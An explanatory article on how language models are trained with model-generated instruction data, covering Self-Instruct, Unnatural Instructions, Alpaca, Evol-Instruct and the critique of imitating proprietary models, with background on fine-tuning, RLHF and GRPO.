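# Self-generated instruction data for training language models, from Self-Instruct to agentic generation

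## Instruction data and how language models are trained on it

Self-generated instruction data is training material that a language model writes to teach itself or another model to carry out requests. Each example pairs a task in ordinary language with a good response, or with a way to score responses. Until 2022, most instruction data came from people. That year, the Self-Instruct method had a model write its own training tasks, starting from a small set of human examples. By 2026, researchers had moved on to agentic generation, in which a model tests and revises a task over several steps before accepting it. The model or system that writes the data is called the generator.

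### From continuing text to following requests

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. Training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model continues a request as it would the opening of any document, and many documents that open with a request never fulfil it.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) show examples of GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, failing to follow plain requests. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story requests, as if it were continuing a list of writing exercises. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. They chose these prompts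 to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. Starting the prompt with worked examples also helped. So GPT-3 often had the ability to do what was asked, but a plain request did not reliably bring it out.

Instruction data closes that gap by showing requests together with their fulfilment. A typical example has three parts. This one, with its instruction shortened, comes from Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*:

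| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the statements describe a cause and its effect. Answer True or False. |
| Input | "The tornado damaged the city"; "Many people were left homeless" |
| Output | True |

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, write the relation between instruction, input and output as M(I, X) = Y, meaning that model M should produce output Y when given instruction I and input X. One instruction can have many inputs. The boundary between instruction and input is not strict. "Write an essay about school safety" needs no input, while "write an essay about the following topic" needs "school safety" as its input.

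Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples like these. A program joins the instruction and input into a prompt, and training raises the probability of the output, token by token. In symbols, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid I, X, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y_t for the t-th token of the output. This is the pretraining objective again, with the difference that only the output counts. (In the Self-Instruct experiments, the researchers set the weight of the prompt's own tokens to zero.) They also varied the layout, sometimes putting "Task:" before the instruction and sometimes not, so that the model would cope with different formats.

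### The human-written datasets

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) call fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each described in words, instruction tuning. The Google team judged that writing a large set of tasks from scratch would be "resource-intensive", so they converted 62 existing research datasets, writing ten templates by hand for each. A template for film reviews might ask whether a review is positive. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a review.

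The researchers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and withheld a whole cluster from training whenever they tested on it. A model tested on whether one sentence follows from another, for example, had seen no tasks of that kind during instruction tuning. The tuned model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters and beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither got worked examples in the prompt. Performance on unseen tasks dropped substantially when the researchers removed the instructions and trained only on inputs and outputs. It kept improving as they added clusters, up to the seven they tried. However, tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on unseen tasks, and it did little for tasks that already amounted to finishing a sentence.

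Several projects set out to collect more varied instruction data. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) drew 61 tasks from instructions that earlier projects had written for their crowdworkers. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a model trained on existing datasets with human-written prompts. The largest public effort, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. One or two other experts reviewed each submission, usually in four to six rounds over several days. Crowdworkers then read the English instructions and flagged whatever was unclear.

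That care went mostly into tasks that researchers already had. Ouyang and colleagues compared these tasks with what OpenAI's customers were asking for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customer use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, using roughly a million examples from each, and compared the resulting models with InstructGPT, their own model trained on customer prompts and human feedback. Human labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

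That comparison used prompts from the same source as InstructGPT's training data. InstructGPT lost a different comparison, in which the test tasks resembled its rival's training data. Wang, Mishra and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct, a model with 11 billion parameters, on their collection and tested it on 119 English tasks it had not seen. It beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. The two results don't settle which data is better in general, but they suggest that a model does best on the kinds of tasks its training collection contains. That is a good reason to want a much wider supply of tasks than 88 volunteers can provide.

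Human annotation is also more expensive than generation. Honovich and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per human-annotated example, not counting the cost of designing the task and the interface. Generating an example with an OpenAI model cost them about $0.02 at December 2022 prices. For 64,000 examples, that is at least $32,000 for human annotation and about $1,300 for generation. Of 200 generated examples that they checked by hand, 56.5% were correct, so each correct example cost under four cents.

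### Learning from scores

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model one good response per prompt but gives no information about the responses the model would have produced itself. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses. The model attempts a task, and each attempt, called a rollout, receives a score. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more likely and those of low-scoring rollouts less likely.

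For InstructGPT the scores came, indirectly, from people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the work had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote model responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the model. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences. The difference between its scores for two responses stands for the log odds that a person would prefer the first.
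3. The fine-tuned model practised on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model scoring each response. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), plus a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first stage.

Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The two fine-tuning runs for the largest InstructGPT model together used less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Human judgement was the scarce resource, and it was not especially consistent, as two labelers agreed on which response was better only about 73% of the time.

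Tasks with a definite answer can be scored without people. A verifier checks correctness, for example by comparing the final answer with a stored one or running a set of tests on a piece of code. Training with a verifier usually uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, at first with a trained reward model as the scorer. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models.

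PPO needs to know whether a score is better or worse than expected, and it gets that expectation from another network, typically about as large as the model in training. GRPO drops this network. It samples a group of G rollouts on the same task and compares them with one another. If r_i is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

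Every token in the rollout receives this same advantage. Training raises the tokens' probabilities if the advantage is positive and lowers them if it is negative, within a limit on how much one update can change them.

Take a task with eight rollouts, of which two are correct. The verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (This divides by the group size inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives slightly smaller numbers.)

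If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are then all zero, and the same happens if all eight succeed.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Average size of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
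| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

This is why a training task must be neither impossible nor trivial for the model being trained. At either extreme, the rollouts use computing time but the model learns nothing from the rewards. Between the extremes, tasks across a fairly wide range of difficulty give a useful signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The table shows this effect in the large advantage given to a lone success among eight answers.

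Whether a task appears impossible also depends on how many times the model tries it. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all eight rollouts in about two groups out of three. With 64 rollouts, the number that *DeepSeekMath* used, that happens about 4% of the time. An easy task can also score zero on every rollout if its stored answer is wrong, and the scores alone can't distinguish it from a task that is too hard. This is a real risk when a model writes both the tasks and the answers.

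### Judges, rubrics and agents

No program can check an essay on school safety. For such tasks, researchers use a judge, a language model that scores the response (or, in some systems, the task itself). They often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, to make its scores less arbitrary. A rubric for the essay might award three points for measures a school could carry out, two for addressing their cost and one for staying under 500 words. An essay that meets only the first and last criteria earns four of six points, a reward of 0.67, which GRPO can use just as it uses a 1 or a 0.

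A judge's scores can also mislead training, because the formula uses only differences within the group. If a judge scores eight equally good essays between 0.66 and 0.68, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns those trivial gaps into full-sized advantages. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, warn that a reliable judge may not exist for open-ended or subjective text.

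The same textbook defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt what they do. An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a harness, the code that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and passes back the results. A generator of instruction data need not be an agent. It can be a script that sends a fixed prompt to a model 50,000 times and filters the replies. The model in such a script gets no feedback on the tasks it writes, whereas an agent can run a task and change it if every attempt fails.

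### Three meanings of "self-generated"

Writers on the subject sometimes call data "self-generated" even when the model that trains on it did not write it. In the strict sense of the term, the same model writes the data and trains on it. In distillation, a model trains on data written by a different and usually stronger model. *Unnatural Instructions* used distillation, training a much smaller model on examples written by an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Other methods split the work among several models, with one proposing tasks, another attempting them and perhaps a third checking the results. These may be separate systems or copies of one model in different roles, so a method that splits the work may or may not train a model on its own output.

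When a student model improves after training on a stronger teacher's data, it has probably gained some of the teacher's ability. If a model improves after training on its own data, the gain has to come from another source, such as a filter that discards bad examples, a verifier that adds outside information, or an ability the model already had but did not show when asked.

In the original Self-Instruct experiment, GPT-3 wrote the tasks and the responses, and Wang, Kordi and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on them. Even specialists sometimes confuse this with how later projects used the method. Van Duijn and colleagues, for example, describe Self-Instruct as a demonstration that smaller, open models can learn from data "generated entirely by a stronger, proprietary model".

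## 2022: Self-Instruct, a model that writes its own training tasks

GPT-3 sometimes answered a request by writing more requests. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues used this weakness to produce training data. They gave GPT-3 a list of tasks to extend, then had it attempt the tasks with worked examples in the prompt. They removed unusable material with simple rules and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the rest.

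### The algorithm, step by step

The process starts with 175 seed tasks, which the researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote without referring to existing datasets. Each has an instruction and one instance, meaning an input (which may be empty) and its output. Twenty-five are classification tasks, where the output must come from a small set of labels such as "positive", "negative" and "mixed". The 175 tasks form a pool, and GPT-3 adds to it in rounds.

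To start each round, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two written earlier by GPT-3. It lists them as Task 1 to Task 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list, and the program stops it at Task 16, so one prompt gives at most seven new instructions. The two generated examples are included to increase variety.

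GPT-3 then labels each new instruction as a classification task or not. The prompt for this step contains 12 classification tasks and 19 other tasks, each with the correct label.

That decision determines how GPT-3 writes the instances. For most tasks it works input-first. The prompt shows several worked tasks followed by the new instruction, and GPT-3 writes an input and then the output. If the instruction is to sort a list, it writes a list and then sorts it. If the task needs no input, it writes only the output.

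For classification tasks, working input-first gave lopsided data. When asked for examples of detecting grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence, presumably because most sentences in its training text are grammatical. A model trained on such data could learn to answer "no error" every time. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 work output-first for these tasks, writing each possible label and then an input to fit it. One worked example in the prompt, about spotting promotional emails, gives the label "Promotion" followed by an announcement of a sale, then "Not Promotion" followed by an ordinary message. Writing the labels first makes it much more likely that every label gets an example, although nothing checks that the input fits the label.

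Next, a program filters the results. It rejects instructions that are too long, too short, or too similar to one already in the pool. It also rejects instructions that contain words such as "image" or "graph", since GPT-3 could process only text. Finally, it removes duplicate instances, instances that have the same input but different outputs, and outputs that merely repeat the input. The remaining tasks join the pool, and their instructions can serve as examples in later prompts.

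Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the same GPT-3 model with two passes through the collected data. Generating the data cost about $600, or less than one cent per instance, and fine-tuning cost $338. No person or program checked at any point whether the outputs were correct.

### How the similarity filter works

The filter measures word overlap with ROUGE-L, the same score that researchers use to grade a model's answers. It is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, ignoring any other words in between. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, then

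$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m + n}$$

This is the harmonic mean of L/m and L/n, the shares of each text that the common sequence covers. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Self-Instruct accepts a new instruction only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction in the pool.

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about autumn", and GPT-3 generates "Write a short story about autumn". Both have six words, and they share five in the same order ("write a short … about autumn"). The score is 2 × 5 / (6 + 6) ≈ 0.83, so the program rejects the second instruction. With four shared words, the score would be 0.67 and the program would accept it.

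A poem and a story are different pieces of writing, however, and training on both might have been useful. The filter makes mistakes in the other direction too:

| New instruction | Words shared with "Write a short poem about autumn" | ROUGE-L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short story about autumn | 5 | 0.83 | Reject |
| Translate a short poem about autumn into French | 5 | 0.71 | Reject |
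| Compose some brief verses on the fall season | 0 | 0 | Accept |

The program rejects the translation task even though it calls for a different skill, and accepts the last instruction, which only rewords the original.

The filter also wastes much of the generated text, because each new instruction has to differ from every earlier one. In *SeDi-Instruct*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) found that a version of Self-Instruct using ChatGPT as the generator had to produce 24,000 instructions to obtain 10,000 acceptable ones, and the share of rejections grew with the pool. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 reduced rejections to about 20%. To compensate for the extra repetition, they grouped similar instructions into clusters and built each training batch from different clusters. Their full method cost up to 36% less than Self-Instruct and produced a more accurate model, but it also replaced weak seed tasks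 during training, so these gains can't all be attributed to the looser filter.

Many later projects compare meanings instead of words, using an embedding model that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, counts two prompts as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.8. It uses embeddings because filters based on word overlap can remove prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, combines embeddings with a measure of character overlap and sends suspected duplicates to a judge model. *SeRL* (2025), a reinforcement learning method, still uses the original ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.7 and adds a filter for difficulty.

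### What GPT-3 wrote

The finished dataset had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks, and about 44% of the instances had no input. The texts were short, with outputs averaging 19 words.

Some of the tasks were inventive. One instruction was to describe a video game using only verbs, and GPT-3 described *The Legend of Zelda* as "Explore, fight, solve, upgrade, repeat". Another output was a letter from a pet whose owner had become less affectionate. To measure variety, Wang and colleagues used a parser to find each instruction's main verb and its object, such as "write" and "story". The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for 14% of the dataset. This figure makes the data look a little more varied than it was, because the parser found a verb and object in only about half of the instructions. Among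 the instructions where it did, the share was about 28%.

One of the researchers then checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance each:

| What the researcher checked | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The instruction makes sense as a task | 92% |
| The input suits the instruction | 79% |
| The output is right | 58% |
| All three parts pass | 54% |

The last figure comes from a sample of 200, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points. If the figure holds for the whole dataset, roughly 38,000 of the 82,439 instances contained a mistake. In the notes that accompany the public data, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and ask users to treat the data with caution and look for better ways to filter it.

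GPT-3 was much better at writing tasks than at carrying them out. When the instruction was "What is your salary?", it produced a few lines of Python code. Another task was to find the candidate with the highest salary, but the input contained only unexplained numbers, and the output was "Highest salary". Some instructions made no sense as tasks, such as "The house on fire! go!", which GPT-3 answered with advice to fetch a pan of water from the kitchen.

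The check was also fairly lenient. In one example that the researchers list as fully valid, the instructions for tying shoelaces end with wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the loose end. In another, the response to a request for a random password is a Python function. A stricter reader would probably have put the share of valid examples below 54%.

### Two tests of the tuned model

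The first test used the 119 unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, with 100 instances of each and no worked examples in the prompt. The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from each of two human-made collections.

| Model | Instruction data | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | T0 | 37.9 |
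| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | OpenAI's own data | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct, then Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

Self-Instruct raised GPT-3's score by 33.1 points, to within a point of InstructGPT-001, an early version of InstructGPT that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Wang and colleagues compared against this version because it was the closest match to their own set-up. Later versions used more data or reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that generated data worked as well as OpenAI's full method.

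A large part of the 33-point gain may have come from GPT-3 learning to give a short answer and stop. Untuned GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping, and the researchers set no stopping rule in this test. Extra text sharply lowers a ROUGE-L score. If the right answer is a single word and the model gives it but then adds 29 irrelevant words, the score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 30), or about 6.5 out of 100, which is close to GPT-3's average. T5-LM, a much smaller untuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 25.7 on the same test.

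For the second test, the researchers wrote 252 new tasks that ordinary users might bring, such as programming or writing emails and social media posts. Two of the researchers rated the responses from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid) without knowing which model had produced each one. If A and B both count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model was 5% behind InstructGPT-001 and further behind later versions of InstructGPT. It clearly beat the versions of GPT-3 tuned on T0 or Super-NaturalInstructions data.

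Super-NaturalInstructions thus gave the better model on its own kind of task, and Self-Instruct gave the better model on everyday requests. This fits the earlier evidence that a model does best on tasks like those in its training data. It also means Self-Instruct may have had an advantage in the second test, because the same research group wrote both the seed tasks and the test tasks. The average ROUGE-L score between a seed instruction and its closest match in the test was 0.34 for the new tasks and 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions. Both scores are low, and only one instruction ("answer the following question") appeared in both the seeds and the new tasks, so the advantage was probably small.

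The two raters were reasonably consistent. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75 on whether a response was acceptable and 0.58 on its exact grade.

### Why flawed data could still help

A model could improve by training on its own work even though almost half of the examples contained mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the flawed examples were still in the right format or partly correct. A model can still learn from an incorrect answer to a classification question that it should respond with one of the labels and then stop, which untuned GPT-3 was bad at doing.

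Later experiments support this explanation. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions. After training on one instance per task, the model answered 97% of classification questions with one of the allowed labels, up from 27%, and its accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%. But picking an allowed label at random scored 42.6%, so nearly all of the improvement at that stage could have come from learning what an answer looks like. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model did eventually learn more than the format.

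In another experiment, the training prompts included worked examples with wrong answers. This made almost no difference when each task had 50 or fewer training instances. The experiment doesn't directly test data like Self-Instruct's, however, because the outputs that the model learned to produce were still correct.

Format does not explain everything about models trained on generated instructions either. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 2023 model trained on data generated with a version of the Self-Instruct method. When they removed the task descriptions from its prompts, its score on tasks that call for free text fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so the model had evidently been using the descriptions.

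Flawed data is much riskier for a model that already follows instructions well. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on partly incorrect data. The original model gave nearly perfect results in the areas tested, but with as little as 10% incorrect data, its accuracy and safety dropped sharply. GPT-4o could already answer questions, so good examples could add little to offset the damage from bad ones. GPT-3 in 2022 still had to learn to follow instructions, so it had more to gain from the good examples than to lose from the bad ones.

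### More data or better answers

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes to find out how much data was needed. The smallest subset was the 175 seed tasks alone. Human ratings on the 252 new tasks improved as the data grew, but almost levelled off after about 16,000 of the 52,000 instructions. Scores on Super-NaturalInstructions levelled off after only a few hundred, perhaps because the generated tasks were so unlike the ones in that test.

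Improving the answers worked better. The researchers used InstructGPT-003, the best general-purpose model available to them, to write a new output for every instance, leaving the instructions and inputs unchanged. GPT-3 did 10% better in the human evaluation when trained on this version than on the original data. The improvement came from distillation, but it also shows that the errors had hurt performance after all, and that GPT-3's tasks were good enough to be worth answering properly.

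### Limitations

Wang and colleagues expected the method to work best on tasks common in GPT-3's training text. The generator produces likely text, so unusual requests will be rare in the data, and the tuned model may handle them poorly. They also suspected that the method depends on a large model, which would make it inaccessible to many research groups, but they had not tested smaller generators. The FLAN results had shown a similar drawback for human-written data.

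The researchers also worried about bias, because generated tasks go back into the prompts and stereotypes in the model's output could become stronger with each round. They had already seen one sign of the model's existing biases in its difficulty producing balanced labels. The six human-written examples in every prompt limit how far the tasks can drift within one run, but they don't prevent the loss of variety that can occur over time when later models train on the output of earlier ones.

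### *Unnatural Instructions* and the choice of generator

In the same month, Honovich and colleagues released *Unnatural Instructions*, which needed even less human writing. They took 15 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and arranged them in five sets of three. Each prompt contained one set as Examples 1 to 3, and text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, wrote Example 4.

The generator wrote tasks and answers in separate steps. It sampled the instruction and input, allowing less likely words, to encourage variety. For the output, it used the most probable token every time, to favour accuracy. Generating everything in one step lowered the trained model's score by 1.7 points in a small-scale comparison. The prompt also had a field for constraints on the answer, such as "the output should be 'Yes' or 'No'". Leaving out that field lowered the score by about five points.

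The filters were simpler than Self-Instruct's and removed only incomplete examples, copies of the prompt's examples and exact duplicates. Even so, 200 examples checked by hand covered 117 kinds of task. The inputs were also less similar to one another than those in Super-NaturalInstructions.

This process gave 68,478 examples. The generator then reworded the instructions in a looser style. "Summarize the article in a sentence" might become a remark about a college roommate who wants to know what the article means. With the rewordings, the dataset grew to 240,670 examples. The researchers used the data to fine-tune a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, and compared it with the same model tuned on human-made data:

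| Training data | Examples | Super-NaturalInstructions | T0 test tasks | BIG-bench Hard | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 64,000 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| *Unnatural Instructions* | 64,000 | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
| The same, with rewordings | 240,670 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 50.7 |

BIG-bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks, and LMentry tests basic language abilities. Training on the generated data gave better scores on every test except the one that resembled the human-made training data. However, the large gain on BIG-bench Hard seems to be mostly due to the test's format. When the researchers used a version that phrases every task as a question with clear instructions, all three tuned models scored between 29 and 30.

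They found no levelling-off like the one in Self-Instruct. Scores rose by about the same amount each time the number of examples doubled, up to 64,000. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a constant gain per doubling means that each additional example raises scores by less than the one before. The two studies also used different generators, trained models and tests.

Honovich and colleagues then tried untuned GPT-3 as the generator, training T5 on 2,000 examples each time and testing it on Super-NaturalInstructions tasks:

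| Model that wrote the instructions and inputs | Model that wrote the outputs | Score of the trained T5 |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

GPT-3's tasks were almost as useful as those of the tuned model, but its outputs made the data nearly worthless. They often began with the right answer and then continued with repetition or unrelated text. Yet GPT-3 had also written all the outputs for Self-Instruct, and that data worked. The prompts probably explain the difference. In *Unnatural Instructions*, the generator's prompt contained only the task and the word "Output:". Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 several worked tasks first, and their program cut off the text as soon as GPT-3 started another task.

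More recent models show a similar split between variety and quality. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as generators of training data. The pretrained version wrote more varied data in three of four areas. In the fourth, predicting the output of computer programs, it copied phrases from the examples in the prompt. The tuned version generally wrote more realistic data. The researchers then had the pretrained model draft each problem and the tuned model correct it. They trained a small Llama model separately on 1,000 school mathematics problems from each source and tested it on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems. It solved about 18% after training on the tuned model's problems, 22% with the pretrained model's and 30% with the corrected drafts.

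## 2023: Stronger teachers, harder instructions and the limits of imitation

Self-Instruct had worked better when a stronger OpenAI model rewrote GPT-3's answers. In 2023, researchers had a stronger commercial model write both the tasks and the answers, then trained a smaller model on them. This turned self-generation into distillation. The method was cheap and the first results looked impressive, but researchers soon disagreed about how much of the stronger model's ability the smaller one had acquired.

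### Alpaca

The best-known example is *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which a team at Stanford University released in March 2023. The team started from the 175 seed tasks of Self-Instruct and replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions well. With a simplified version of the method, they generated 52,000 instructions and outputs for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, in three hours on eight graphics processors for less than $100.

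Five students on the team compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on Self-Instruct's everyday tasks, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, and the team acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. The team also found that Alpaca stated falsehoods more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

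The Alpaca team allowed only academic use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms of use prohibited developers from using OpenAI's models to build competitors.

### Evol-Instruct: making instructions harder

Most of Alpaca's instructions were easy. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method in which ChatGPT repeatedly rewrites existing instructions. The researchers started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and ran four rounds. In each round, a program chose one of six rewriting prompts at random for each instruction. Five of them make the instruction harder, which the researchers call in-depth evolving:

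- add a constraint or requirement
- ask for more depth or breadth
- replace general concepts with specific ones
- require more steps of reasoning
- add complicated input, such as a database table or a piece of code.

The sixth prompt is for in-breadth evolving. The model is supposed to write a new instruction in the same domain, about as long and difficult as the original but on a rarer subject.

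The in-depth prompts ask for a version that is only "a bit harder" and at most 20 words longer. The researchers feared that too many extremely complex instructions would make the trained model worse at other tasks. Three rewrites of a simple question might look like this (the example is illustrative):

| Operation | Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A train travels 120 miles at 60 miles per hour. How long does the journey take? | 2 hours |
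| Add a constraint | A train travels 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and stops for 10 minutes at each of three stations. How long does the journey take? | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Require more reasoning | A train leaves at 9:40, travels 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and stops for 10 minutes at each of three stations. Can a passenger who needs 8 minutes to change trains catch the 12:15? | No, the passenger is 3 minutes late |
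| Ask for more depth | The same, followed by: If not, how fast would the train have to travel between stops for the passenger to catch it? | About 61.5 miles per hour |

ChatGPT also writes a new response each time. An elimination step then rejects the rewrite in any of four cases:

1. ChatGPT judges that the new instruction adds nothing to the old one.
2. The response contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which suggests that ChatGPT could not do the task.
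3. The response contains only punctuation and very common words.
4. The instruction repeats phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

When a rewrite is rejected, the earlier version of the instruction returns to the pool for another attempt in the next round. The final dataset had about 250,000 instructions, including the original 52,000. Four rounds could produce at most 208,000 rewrites, so about 95% must have passed. None of the four rules tests whether the response is correct. If ChatGPT had wrongly answered "65 miles per hour" to the last question about the train, the example would probably have passed.

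To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of the examples and called the result WizardLM. They compared it with Vicuna, a version of the same model trained on about 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had written the responses in both datasets, so the main difference was who wrote the instructions. The researchers built a test of 218 tasks, many of them difficult, and ten annotators ranked the models' answers. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on this test and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own test.

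Human annotators preferred ChatGPT to WizardLM overall, choosing ChatGPT in 40.8% of comparisons and WizardLM in 28.0%. On the hardest tasks they preferred WizardLM, by 42.9% to 35.0%. But when the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge, ChatGPT won on the hard tasks too, and WizardLM was weak at code, mathematics and reasoning. The researchers attribute the disagreement between GPT-4 and the annotators partly to people's liking for tidy, vivid formatting.

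### The imitation critique

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models trained on ChatGPT's output were as good as they looked. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on two kinds of data, broad and narrow. The broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online with about 37,000 ChatGPT answers from other public sources. The narrow dataset imitated Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The researchers started with ten question-answer pairs from that test and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones.

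About 70 crowdworkers compared answers to 255 prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the answers from the broadly trained model as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet the broad data did not improve the models on any of the benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. On Natural Questions it made them worse:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
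| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow ChatGPT data | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked about the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation model gave an overview, a list and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

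Adding more imitation data barely improved the ratings, whereas starting from a larger pretrained model improved both ratings and benchmark scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. They recommended building better pretrained models instead of collecting more ChatGPT output.

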